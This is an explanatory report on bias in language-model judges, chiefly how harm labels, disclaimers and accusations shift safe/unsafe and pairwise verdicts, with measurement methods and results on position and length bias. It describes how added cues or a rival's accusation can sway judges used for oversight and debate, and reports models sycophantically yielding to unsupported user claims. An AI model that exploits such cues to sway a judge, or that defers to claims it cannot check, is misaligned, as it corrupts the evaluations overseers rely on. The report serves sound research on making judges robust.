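# Harm labels and accusations as sources of bias in language-model judges

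## How a language model judges, and how bias in it is measured

AI developers now use language models to grade much of the output of other language models. The grading model reads a response, sometimes beside a rival response, and returns a score, a preference, or a ruling that the text is safe or unsafe. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. Here, the grading model is called a *model judge*, and whatever it returns is its *verdict*. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that the practice spread because human rating is slow and expensive, and because the older automatic measures count the words a text shares with a reference answer, which works badly for stories or instructions.

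A language-model judge's verdict can depend on more than the content of a response. It can change with the order of two answers, their length, a cited authority or an emotional tone, and also with a remark that a response is dangerous or offensive. Such a remark is very easy to add, and may appear in the response itself or come from an upstream filter, the judge's own instructions or a rival with something to gain. Whether the remark should affect the verdict is partly a matter of argument, but researchers first have to measure whether it does.

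### What a model judge does

Gu and colleagues write the process as

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{\text{LLM}}(x \oplus C)$$

where $x$ is the text to judge, $C$ is the context (instructions, criteria, perhaps some earlier conversation), $\oplus$ joins the two into one input, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the evaluation that the model $P_{\text{LLM}}$ generates from it. The joining matters for everything that follows. Instructions, response and any note attached to the response reach the model as a single input, and nothing in the mechanics marks the note as irrelevant.

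In the simplest form, the judge scores one response, for example from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. In pairwise judging, it sees a question with two responses and picks the better one, and some setups also allow a tie. In the third common form, the judge chooses between two categories. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave its judges a question and a response and required a line reading SAFE or UNSAFE, followed by a score and a one-sentence reason. Some newer judges also have tools. The judges in *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) could query a database or run code before deciding whether another AI agent had completed its task or failed.

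Model judges are best known for their use in benchmarks. Arena-Hard, for example, gives each candidate model 500 user prompts. A judge compares each answer with that of a fixed baseline model, and the candidate's share of wins determines its place on a leaderboard. Judges' verdicts are also used in training. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes developers using model judges to label and filter training data for other models, so a judge's bias can carry over to the models trained on that data. In moderation, *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes companies placing safety judges such as Llama Guard around a deployed model to classify users' requests and the model's replies as permitted or prohibited. A biased verdict there immediately causes a refusal or lets a harmful answer through.

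Debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two equally capable models argue over the answer to a question, and a less capable judge, human or machine, reads the exchange and decides. Irving and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018. They hoped, as *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) summarises it, that each debater's best strategy would be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) sets out the hypothesis behind this hope, that lies are easier to refute than the truth. The verdict would also determine the debaters' rewards during training, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) bases its argument on this arrangement. Results so far are mixed. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports better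 accuracy among human judges, but weaker model judges showed no comparable gain in most settings and sometimes got worse. Debate differs from an ordinary benchmark in that whoever describes a response to the judge has a stake in the verdict.

### Holding the content fixed

To measure bias, a researcher collects the judge's verdicts on a fixed set of responses, then adds a *cue* (a feature that leaves the substance of a response unchanged) and collects the verdicts again. The judge counts as biased by the cue if more verdicts change than would have changed without it. Gupta and colleagues fixed 1,520 responses before any judging began and varied one sentence in the judge's instructions, so each response served as its own control.

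Asking a judge for its reasons does not reliably reveal bias. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented dates and authorship to answers. None of the judges' explanations mentioned these cues, even where the cues had shifted the verdicts. The explanations referred instead to clarity, fluency and completeness.

Suppose the right verdict for every item is known. Each item then falls into one of four cells:

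| | Right with the cue | Wrong with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Right without the cue** | $a$ | $b$ |
| **Wrong without the cue** | $c$ | $d$ |

The *flip rate* is the share of originally correct verdicts that the cue overturns:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b}{a+b}$$

Brown and colleagues call this measure the "harmful flip rate" and use it because it counts only the cases in which a cue does damage. They also compute it separately for work that deserved to pass and work that deserved to fail, which separates undue severity from undue leniency. Other researchers use "flip rate" for different measures, so figures from these studies should not be ranked together. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) counts any departure from the judge's own earlier verdict, right or wrong, which measures stability rather than correctness. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, adds no cue and counts how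 often repeated runs depart from the majority verdict.

Pairwise judging often has no known right answer, and the natural measure there is the *win-rate shift*. If one side wins $w_0$ of $N$ comparisons without the cue and $w_1$ once its responses carry it, then

$$\text{win-rate shift} = 100 \cdot \frac{w_1 - w_0}{N}$$

in percentage points, with a tie usually counting as half a win. An answer that wins 52 comparisons in 100 without a warning label and 44 with one has a shift of −8 points. *The Silent Judge* compares two cued conditions instead, giving the favourable label first to one answer and then to the other. That difference tends to come out larger than one taken against an uncued baseline, since the labels push in opposite directions in the two conditions.

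Where a researcher places a cue can hide a judge's bias. If a judge marks down any answer that carries the cue, and the researcher attaches it only to the worse answers, the judge will look more accurate than it does without the cue. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore recommend placing a cue where it could lead the judge to the wrong choice, or on each response in turn.

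For safe-or-unsafe rulings Gupta and colleagues use a *signed verdict shift*. Code each verdict $v_i$ as 1 for UNSAFE and 0 for SAFE; then

$$\Delta V = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(v_i^{\text{cue}} - v_i^{\text{plain}}\right)$$

A positive value means that the judge became stricter, and a negative value means that it became more lenient. A flip rate doesn't show this direction, but averaging signed values can be misleading because shifts in opposite directions cancel. When *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) showed judges what other agents had said, some judges raised their ratings of an identical answer and others lowered them. The average change across those judges could be near zero even though individual ratings changed.

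### The noise floor

A judge may give different verdicts on identical input. How often it does so is its *noise floor*, and a flip rate means little unless it is compared with this floor.

To reduce variation in a judge's verdicts, researchers usually fix the model version and set its "temperature", which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, did both and ran four judges ten times each on the same material. Between pairs of runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 5% to 10%, depending on the benchmark. Ayyagari suspects that the way cloud servers batch calculations causes these changes, but did not isolate the cause. Yagubyan tested two older OpenAI judges at ordinary temperature on deliberately well-matched answers and found that 13.6% of runs departed from the majority.

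Newer judges still sometimes change their verdicts when given the same prompt again. Lukassen and colleagues sent each original prompt twice to five judges from 2026, which repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts on a set of varied user questions. Claude Haiku 5.5 changed about 9% of its verdicts on that set and under 1% on a set of mathematics and science questions. The noise floor therefore depends on both the judge and the set of items, and a figure taken from another benchmark may be wrong by a factor of ten.

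To correct for noise, Lukassen and colleagues take the share of verdicts that change with the cue and subtract the share that change when the same prompt is run again. They call the result the *excess*. The correction changed their conclusions about how chat models compare with typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. By the raw share of unchanged verdicts, the typical decision model looked steadier than the typical 2026 chat model in eight of eleven tests. After the subtraction, it looked steadier in only three.

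There remains the possibility that an observed difference is luck. Because the same items appear with and without the cue, the appropriate check is a paired one, and the standard choice is McNemar's test. It ignores the items on which the judge was right both times or wrong both times and compares the two counts of changed verdicts, $b$ and $c$. If the cue does nothing, the cued run is just another run of the same judge, and a changed verdict is as likely to have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right. So $b$ should behave like the number of heads in $b+c$ tosses of a fair coin. For large counts, the statistic

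$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

approximates the same test. The two counts also give the change in the rate itself, $100(b-c)/N$ points, the form in which *FutureBench* (2026) reports differences over 902 paired items. The same cells work for SAFE and UNSAFE in place of right and wrong, and the test then concerns a shift towards strictness or leniency.

Researchers who test many cues also need to correct for the number of comparisons, because at the usual 5% threshold one ineffective cue in twenty will appear to work. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) adjusts its McNemar tests for 18 comparisons.

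### A worked example

Take 200 replies, all of them harmless, and a judge that correctly rules 190 of them safe. A researcher adds a cue to every reply, and 12 of the 190 verdicts change to unsafe. The flip rate is 12/190, or 6.3%. The judge's noise floor is 1%. Suppose also that 2 of the 10 replies it had wrongly ruled unsafe now come out safe. (All the numbers are invented.)

| | Safe with the cue | Unsafe with the cue | Total |
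|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe without the cue** | 178 | 12 | 190 |
| **Unsafe without the cue** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Repetition alone would change about 2 of the 190 verdicts. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing 12 or more changes is below one in a million. McNemar's test, with $b = 12$ and $c = 2$, gives a probability of 0.013 for a split at least this lopsided. The cue very probably moved the judge toward ruling replies unsafe, with a signed shift of +5 points. This change is bigger than the flip rate suggests, because the share of harmless replies ruled unsafe doubled from 5% to 10%.

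The evidence is weaker than the one-in-a-million figure suggests. If the noise floor comes from a single repetition of the 190 items, "1%" means that two verdicts changed, and the true rate could plausibly be near 4%. Twelve changes would then be unremarkable, so it is worth running several repetitions. The result of McNemar's test also depends on a few verdicts. If 4 of the 10 wrong verdicts had become right instead of 2, the p-value would be 0.077, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

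A statistically significant bias can still be small. Lukassen and colleagues count a bias only when the lower end of the 95% interval for the excess over the noise floor is above 5 percentage points. The interval around 12 out of 190 runs from roughly 3.7% to 10.7%. Subtracting the noise floor brings the lower end to about 2.7 points, so this judge's bias would count as unclear under their rule. They concede that the margin is a judgment call and also report results for margins of 2 and 10 points. With the 2-point margin, this judge would count as biased.

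The experiment also doesn't show that the *meaning* of the cue changed the verdict. Any added sentence might have had the same effect, so a careful design includes a neutral one. Lukassen and colleagues attached notes giving an assistant's identity, for instance as a refugee, and used a note reading "software engineer" as a control. For the typical decision model, the identity notes changed 3 verdicts in 100 beyond noise, which would have looked like prejudice if the control had not changed 4.

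The figure of 6.3% also depends on the set of replies tested. Cues mostly flip close calls. Across most of the tests on decision models, 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6 flipped, compared with 3% of those given with a probability above 0.9. The same judge and cue would therefore produce a higher flip rate on replies that were harder to judge. A cue that misled the judge on these 200 harmless replies might also be informative on a set in which many replies were harmful, so the result alone cannot show whether it would be better to ignore the cue.

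### Why agreement with human raters is not enough

Most developers validate a judge more simply, by comparing its verdicts with people's. *PromptOps* (2026) treats agreement with the intended evaluation policy, usually represented by human annotations, as a central quality criterion, to be interpreted relative to how much the annotators agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a typical case, the judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time on 90 items, and the annotators agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. Such a figure is good evidence that the judge broadly does its job, but poor evidence about bias.

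Overall accuracy can hide a bias, partly because the cue that triggers it may be rare. If the judge in the worked example is right on 95% of plain items and 90% of cued ones, and one item in twenty has the cue, its overall accuracy falls from 95% to 94.75%. In a validation set of 90 items, a single verdict changes accuracy by more than one percentage point, so nobody would notice the drop. Anyone who learned about the cue could still exploit the bias by adding the cue on purpose.

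An agreement rate also doesn't measure how the disagreements are distributed. Chehbouni and colleagues draw on measurement theory to distinguish random error, which makes results inconsistent, from systematic error, which makes them invalid. Random error tends to average out. Ayyagari's main judge changed about 5% of its individual verdicts from run to run, yet the set of top-ranked models stayed the same in all ten runs. Systematic error accumulates. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) report in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human experts more often than the experts agreed with each other, but still often changed its choice when two similar answers swapped places.

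A high overall correlation with human scores can likewise hide poor agreement on some items. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), three judges scored how well two database entries matched, and their scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.92 overall. On the true matches alone, under prompts that revealed the expected label, the correlation fell to between 0.23 and 0.41. Some of that drop may be an artefact, because people had scored all the true matches high, which left little variation to correlate with.

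*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that people have biases too. If raters and judge both favour confident prose, their shared preference raises the agreement rate. *Judging the Judges* (2026) defines bias as a systematic preference that human readers do not share, so it would not count a shared weakness as bias, although the fixed-content test would detect it. The study's comparison with human ratings is still more informative than a general agreement rate, because raters and judges saw the same 30 pairs, chosen to differ in formatting. People preferred the formatted version 57% of the time, and four of the five judges chose it more often, by 17 to 40 percentage points. The comparison used ratings from only two annotators, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

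## What a harm label or accusation is, and when it counts as evidence

Swapping the order of two answers gives a judge no information about which is better, so a verdict that changes with the order is an error. But a remark that an answer is dangerous may be true and relevant to what the judge has to decide, so a judge that changes its verdict in response is not necessarily biased. To tell whether it is, we need to know roughly how much the remark should have changed the verdict, which depends on the kind of remark.

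### Labels, disclaimers and accusations

A *harm label* is a short statement, without reasons, that a text is dangerous, harmful, prohibited or offensive, such as a moderation filter's "unsafe" mark on a reply. A *disclaimer* is a warning or ethical caveat in a response about its own content, such as an opening warning that the advice could hurt someone. An *accusation* is a claim by an interested party, with or without reasons, that somebody else's response is harmful or offensive.

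Harm labels and accusations differ most in their source. A filter gains nothing from a particular verdict, while a rival in a debate wins if the judge accepts the charge. A rival who writes only "this answer is dangerous" uses the same words as a filter, but the remark still counts as an accusation in this report because the rival's interest affects how much weight it deserves as evidence.

The everyday meaning of "accuse" is slightly different. Fillmore (1968), in *Types of Lexical Information*, compares two sentences. "Harry accused Mary of writing the editorial" takes for granted that Harry thought writing it was bad, and asserts that he named Mary as the writer. "Harry criticized Mary for writing the editorial" takes her authorship for granted, and asserts that he called the thing bad. By that test, most accusations put to a model judge are criticisms, since nobody disputes who wrote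 which response. But a debater can phrase a charge either way. "It explains how to pick a lock" asserts something the judge can confirm by reading, and assumes without argument that explaining it is wrong.

Reasons matter because a judge can test them against the text. In *Correction or Manipulation?*, Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026) grade the grounds for a claim as absent, uncheckable or checkable. "Dangerous" alone gives no grounds. "Dangerous, according to a toxicology handbook" gives grounds that are uncheckable for a judge without the handbook. "Dangerous, because step 3 heats a sealed jar" gives grounds the judge can check in the text. Their experiment is a reason to treat uncheckable grounds as cautiously as a bare label. Simulated users disputed the answers of seven models, sometimes naming a textbook but never reporting what it said. Compared with plain disagreement, naming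 a textbook made five of the models more likely to give in and four worse at telling justified challenges from unjustified ones.

Whether a harm label is true can depend on whose standard applies. Content is "prohibited" if it breaks a written policy, but whether it is "offensive" depends on the audience, and models are poor at predicting what an audience will think. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested eight systems, four general-purpose language models and four built for moderation, on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. None reliably agreed with community members' judgments.

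### Four hard cases

| Case | Who speaks | Reasons | True? | Kind of remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A filter marks a nerve-agent recipe "harmful" | Outside system | None | Yes | Harm label |
| The same filter marks a cake recipe "harmful" | Outside system | None | No | Harm label |
| A reply quotes a slur to explain its history | Nobody comments on the reply | – | – | None of the three |
| A furious rival points out that a reply recommends an adult dose for a child | Interested party | Checkable | Yes | Accusation |

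A judge that condemns everything flagged as harmful will be right about a flagged answer on nerve agents and wrong about one on baking a cake, but its method is equally poor in both cases. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) argues that whether an update is warranted depends on the support available when the judge makes it. A good outcome does not justify the update afterwards. By the same standard, a judge can be excused for following a false flag if the filter has a strong record and the judge has no better information. Some true warnings are part of the answer being judged rather than cues about it. Deleting "Never mix bleach with ammonia" from cleaning advice would make the answer worse, so the fixed-content test does not apply to that warning.

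In the third case, the offensive word is part of the text being judged, a reply that mentions the word without using it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models confuse the two, giving them hateful or false statements along with replies that quoted the statements to rebut them. GPT-4, the most accurate model tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the rebuttals of hate speech and 23% of the rebuttals of misinformation. It also classified 9% of the hate speech rebuttals as hateful and 10% of the misinformation rebuttals as misinformation. These errors were over three times as common where the model had already confused mention with use. GPT-4 is now old, and the 20% has a margin of error of nearly nine points either way, but the distinction is still necessary in any experiment on harm words, because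 a response can contain the word "dangerous" without calling itself dangerous.

The furious rival's point about the dose is an argument, which the judge can check by finding the dose in the reply. The fury is a separate cue and adds nothing to the argument. Basta and colleagues varied the forcefulness of their users' statements and found that stronger wording made only one of the seven models reliably more likely to concede. The two GPT-6 models conceded less often when the wording was stronger. A judge would also be wrong to discount the rival's point because of its tone, because the child would still get the wrong dose.

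### The argument for ignoring labels

Much of the research on biased judges assumes that a judge should ignore any remark attached to a response. Spelled out for labels, the argument runs:

1. A judge should decide on the qualities of the response itself.
2. Attaching a label leaves those qualities as they were.
3. If the verdict changes when the label arrives, something other than those qualities has changed it.
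4. So a judge that yields to a label has made a mistake.

*The Silent Judge* applies this standard to notes about a response's author or date, and counts any consistent change in verdicts as reliance on a shortcut. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) relaxes the standard slightly, treating a judge as faithful if it either ignores the cue or openly says that the cue changed its verdict. This openness makes a judge easier to audit, but a judge that admits to following a worthless accusation is still wrong to follow it.

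The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fallacies* gives the argument some support. In its example of begging the question, somebody argues that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong, but whether an execution is murder is the point in dispute, so a speaker who calls it murder assumes what they had to show. Similarly, calling a response "harmful" assumes the answer when a judge has to decide whether the response is harmful. The entry also lists the fallacy of arousing an audience's prejudices and emotions instead of giving evidence.

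The argument's weak point is its ambiguous first premise. The qualities of the response determine whether a verdict is *correct*, but that doesn't mean a judge may use nothing else to reach one. A patient's condition likewise determines whether a diagnosis is right, yet a sensible doctor still reads the referral letter. A label may be a poor argument and still be decent testimony, just as a stranger's warning that a bridge is out is worth heeding even if the stranger gives no reasons.

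David Hume remarked that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Philosophers disagree, however, about when someone's word is enough. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006), another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, frames the debate as whether testimony is a source of justification in its own right. Reductionists deny that it is, so they would require a judge to have independent grounds for trusting a filter, such as its past accuracy. Anti-reductionists are more willing to take a speaker's word by default, but ordinarily not when the speaker has a known motive to mislead. On either view, an accusation from a rival with no track record is weak evidence.

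Moral testimony is more contentious. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describe pessimists, some of whom hold that nobody can acquire moral knowledge from another person's word, and optimists, who see no special difficulty. This dispute affects the label "offensive" more than the label "dangerous", because whether a procedure produces a toxic gas is a question of chemistry.

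A judge that ignored every warning would score perfectly on a test of bias, but it would miss hazards that somebody had correctly reported to it. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed an answer because a user or a seemingly reliable source suggested another, on questions where half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 resisted the user much more than Claude Sonnet 5 did, adopting the user's answer 21% of the time against 78%. It also resisted the seemingly reliable source much more, adopting that answer 27% of the time against 98%.

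### How much a label is worth

Bayes' rule puts a number on the testimony. Let $H$ mean that a response is harmful and $L$ that it carries the label. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid L)}{P(\neg H \mid L)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \frac{P(L \mid H)}{P(L \mid \neg H)}$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) uses to measure how informative a piece of evidence is. Here it is the rate at which the label appears on harmful responses divided by the rate at which it appears on benign ones. If the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and the label does not change the odds that the response is harmful.

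Take 1,000 responses of which 100 are harmful, and three sources that differ in how freely they complain. (The rates are invented.)

| Source | Harmful responses labelled | Benign responses labelled | Likelihood ratio | Chance of harm with the label | Chance of harm without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagger | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 8 | 47% | 2.4% |
| Rival that accuses often | 90 of 100 | 540 of 900 | 1.5 | 14% | 2.7% |
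| Rival that always accuses | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 1 | 10% | (never occurs) |

The flagger flags most harmful responses and few benign ones, but a flagged response is slightly more likely to be benign than harmful because benign responses are nine times as common. The rival that accuses often catches more of the harmful responses than the flagger, but its accusations are weak evidence because it also accuses many benign responses. When this rival doesn't accuse a response, that is nearly as strong evidence that the response is benign as a missing flag. An accusation from the rival that always accuses leaves the chance of harm at the original 10%, however alarming the wording.

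These figures depend heavily on the starting rate. The same flag would raise the chance of harm to 89% if half of the responses were harmful, but only to about 7% if 1% were. The verdict also depends on how bad each kind of error is. If letting a harmful response through is four times as bad as blocking a benign one, a judge should block any response with more than a 20% chance of harm. At the original starting rate, it should therefore act on the flag and disregard the frequent accuser.

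Often a judge cannot tell what sort of source it is dealing with. Hahn and colleagues handle this by averaging over the possibilities:

$$P(L \mid H) = P(L \mid H, R)\,P(R) + P(L \mid H, \neg R)\,P(\neg R)$$

where $R$ means that the source is reliable, with a matching equation for benign responses. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a note comes from the flagger and a 40% chance that it comes from the rival that always accuses. The note would then appear on 88% of harmful responses and 46% of benign ones, and the chance of harm after seeing it is about 18%, well short of 47%. Replacing the flagger with one that never errs would raise this only to 22%. A modest suspicion that the speaker would have complained anyway therefore limits what any single complaint can achieve.

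People seem to reason somewhat like this. Hahn and colleagues asked 97 school students how convincing various claims should be, including one that a drug was safe. The students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and a report in the journal *Science* more convincing than a circular email. Strong evidence from the reliable source had an extra effect. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites newer work in which a Bayesian model that accounts for an adviser's motives best described how people use advice. These findings don't show that model judges do the same.

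### What the label adds once the judge has read the text

The flagger's 47% is the right answer for a judge that has seen the flag and nothing else. A model judge also has the response in front of it. Writing $T$ for the text, the rule becomes

$$\frac{P(H \mid T, L)}{P(\neg H \mid T, L)} = \frac{P(H \mid T)}{P(\neg H \mid T)} \times \frac{P(L \mid H, T)}{P(L \mid \neg H, T)}$$

The ratio of 8 described the flagger's behaviour across all responses, where flags and harm go together largely because both depend on what the text contains. What matters now is whether the flag still tracks harm among responses with this same text. If the flagger saw only the text, and the judge can assess the text fully, it does not. The new ratio is 1, and

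$$P(H \mid T, L) = P(H \mid T)$$

Statisticians say that the text *screens off* the label from the harm, meaning that once the judge has read the text, the label adds only what the labeller knows and the judge does not.

Suppose the judge reads a reply and estimates a 2% chance of harm, and a filter then flags the reply. If the filter read the same words and found nothing the judge had missed, the estimate should stay at 2%. If the filter drew on separate evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8, the estimate should rise to 14%. Using the full ratio of 8 in the first case would count the same evidence twice. Most real filters probably fall between these two cases.

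A labeller may know more than the judge because it has seen an earlier message in which the user described a plan to hurt someone, or has opened a linked file. Both may also have the same text when only the labeller can understand it. A judge that cannot follow a chemical procedure learns little by reading it. If its estimated probability of harm stays near 10%, the flag gives it almost as much information as it would give a judge that had read nothing. In a debate where the judge is weaker than the debaters, the judge's own reading supplies less of the information an accusation carries, but accusations are also less informative because the debaters want to win.

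A label that carries no information can still legitimately change a verdict if it prompts the judge to reread the text and the judge finds something there that supports the change. Basta and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour by instructing models to treat a user's unsupported claim as a reason to re-check their answer, and to change it only if the re-check supported the change. When users claimed expertise but were wrong, the instruction reduced how often Llama 3.3 70B gave way from 97% to 11%. But its acceptance of correct challenges also fell, from 99% to 38%. On the whole, the instruction made models less willing to change their answers and only slightly better at telling correct challenges from wrong ones.

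Their control prompt asked the model to double-check its answer without suggesting another. This request alone led models to change between 0% and 21% of their correct answers, depending on the model. An experiment on harm labels could use the same request as its neutral control.

### A definition of harm-label bias

*Harm-label bias* is a shift in a judge's verdict, beyond its noise floor, that is larger than the label's evidential worth to a judge that has already read the text. For judges that report probabilities, let $p_0$ be the judge's probability of harm after reading the text, $p_1$ its probability once it also sees the label, and $\lambda$ the likelihood ratio that remains after the reading. The warranted probability and the bias are

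$$p^* = \frac{\lambda p_0}{\lambda p_0 + (1 - p_0)}, \qquad \text{bias} = p_1 - p^*$$

If the judge above goes from 2% to 40% on a label with $\lambda = 8$, the warranted figure is 14% and the bias is 26 percentage points. The judge has treated the label as if the ratio were about 33. A negative result means the judge gave the label too little weight, which is a different error.

The value of $\lambda$ is usually unknown. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, face the same problem with users' opinions, which they regard as evidence that a rational model should weigh. They ask the model how likely an outcome is, and how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome were true or false. They then compute the posterior probability these answers imply and compare it with the one the model gives. They also compare the model's responses when the same opinion is attributed to the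 user and to a third party, which isolates deference to the user. An experimenter could similarly ask a judge how often a filter flags harmful and benign texts, but this would test only whether the judge is consistent, so a judge that wildly overrates the filter could still pass.

A safer approach is to control how informative the label is. Shapira and colleagues told their models what percentage of a source's earlier answers had been correct, and the models followed the source more often as that percentage rose. An experimenter could give a judge a filter's error rates on harmful and benign texts, or tell it that every response in the set carries the same label. In the second case, $\lambda$ is 1 and the judge has been told so, so any shift beyond the noise floor is a bias. Attaching labels at random without telling the judge is less conclusive, because the judge may reasonably treat a label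 as informative.

It also helps to attach true labels to harmful responses that the judge had passed, and false ones to benign responses. If $h$ is the share of true labels that change the verdict to unsafe and $f$ the share of false ones, then the measure that Basta and colleagues take from signal detection theory,

$$d' = z(h) - z(f),$$

where $z$ converts a share into its position on a standard normal curve, indicates how well the judge tells them apart. A judge that follows half of each scores zero, and so does one that follows a twentieth of each. On their factual questions, the GPT-6 models scored between 1.5 and 1.8, and the DeepSeek and Ministral models stayed below 0.9. Those experiments involved disputed answers and no harm labels, so the scores of safety judges could be quite different.

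When a judge returns only SAFE or UNSAFE, plainly harmless responses provide the best evidence of bias. If a competent reader puts the chance of harm at 0.1%, even a label with $\lambda = 8$ raises it only to 0.8%, so a change from SAFE to UNSAFE is very hard to defend. If the reader puts the chance at 40%, the same label raises it to 84%, and the change could be entirely justified.

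## Position and length

A sentence that calls a rival's answer dangerous also lengthens the accuser's text, and it may be the last thing the judge reads. Its length or position could shift the verdict even if the accusation itself had no effect. Any test of harm labels therefore has to separate their effect from the effects of position and length.

*Position bias* is a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the judge's input. Researchers test for it by showing the same two responses in both orders. Suppose the judge must always pick one. In a share $f$ of pairs it picks the first slot both times, in a share $s$ it picks the second slot both times, and otherwise it sticks with the same response. Then

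$$\text{order flips} = f + s, \qquad \text{first-slot win share} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{f - s}{2}$$

As with signed verdict shifts, opposite flips cancel out, so a judge that flips often may show no overall lean.

*Verbosity bias* is a preference for a longer response when the extra words add nothing of value. Adding "unplug it first" to instructions for descaling a kettle improves them, but repeating every step in other words only makes them longer. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises earlier work that splits a response's win rate into a part that does not depend on length and a part that depends on how much information the response contains. That work attributed most of longer responses' advantage to their information, so a judge that often prefers the longer response is not necessarily biased.

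### The MT-Bench tests of 2023

Zheng and colleagues ran the best-known early tests on MT-Bench, their set of 80 multi-turn questions. To test the effect of order, they had GPT-3.5 answer each opening question twice and asked three judges to compare the two answers in both orders.

| Judge | Same result in both orders | Favoured the first slot | Favoured the second slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
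| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |

This was a hard test, because even people sometimes cannot tell two such answers apart. Part of Claude-v1's preference was for the name "Assistant A". Renaming the assistants raised its consistency to 56.2%, and it then favoured the second slot more often than the first.

The length test used 23 answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded the items without adding information, and the researchers put the reworded list in front of the original, so a list of five items became a list of ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time, or for two answers out of 23. With so few answers, GPT-4's true rate could be from about 1% to 28%.

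### Order effects in newer judges

Many newer judges show little overall preference for either position. *Judging the Judges* measured a preference of 0.04 or less for five judges, on a scale where 1 means always choosing the first slot. But the two answers in that test were identical and the judges could declare a tie, which even the 2023 judges did correctly. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) used real pairs of answers and 21 judges, the newest released in March 2026. On MT-Bench, the first slot's win share differed from one half by 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Among the 16 judges tested for flips, the median judge changed 9% of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. On JudgeBench, a harder set whose questions have objectively right answers, the median was 17%, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less on this set.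 The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so judges that reason before answering may behave differently.

A judge can show little overall preference for either position and still change many of its decisions when the order of the arguments is reversed. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, gave 20 judge set-ups two opposing arguments about legal cases that had divided appeal judges. Reversing the order changed between 11% and 58% of outcomes. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed the most, even though it chose the first party only 51% of the time.

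Some of those changes are probably noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which changed its answer in 11% of cases, gave its more common answer 92% of the time when it saw no arguments. At that rate, two runs can disagree in up to 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or about 15%, of cases, so order may have had no effect on it. If GPT-5-nano's answers are as stable with arguments as without them, the same calculation shows that noise could explain changes in at most 40% of cases, so order would still account for much of its 58%.

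For other judges, noise explains none of the position effect. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small judges with all randomness removed. Showing 100 pairs again in the same order changed no verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. Consistent verdicts on repeated runs therefore don't rule out position bias.

The slot a judge favours can depend on where the source text appears in the prompt. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare pairs of summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, with each pair shown in both orders. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first slot both times in 52% of pairs and the second slot both times in 1%. When the article came after them, the figures were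 7% and 26%. Judges favoured the slot next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

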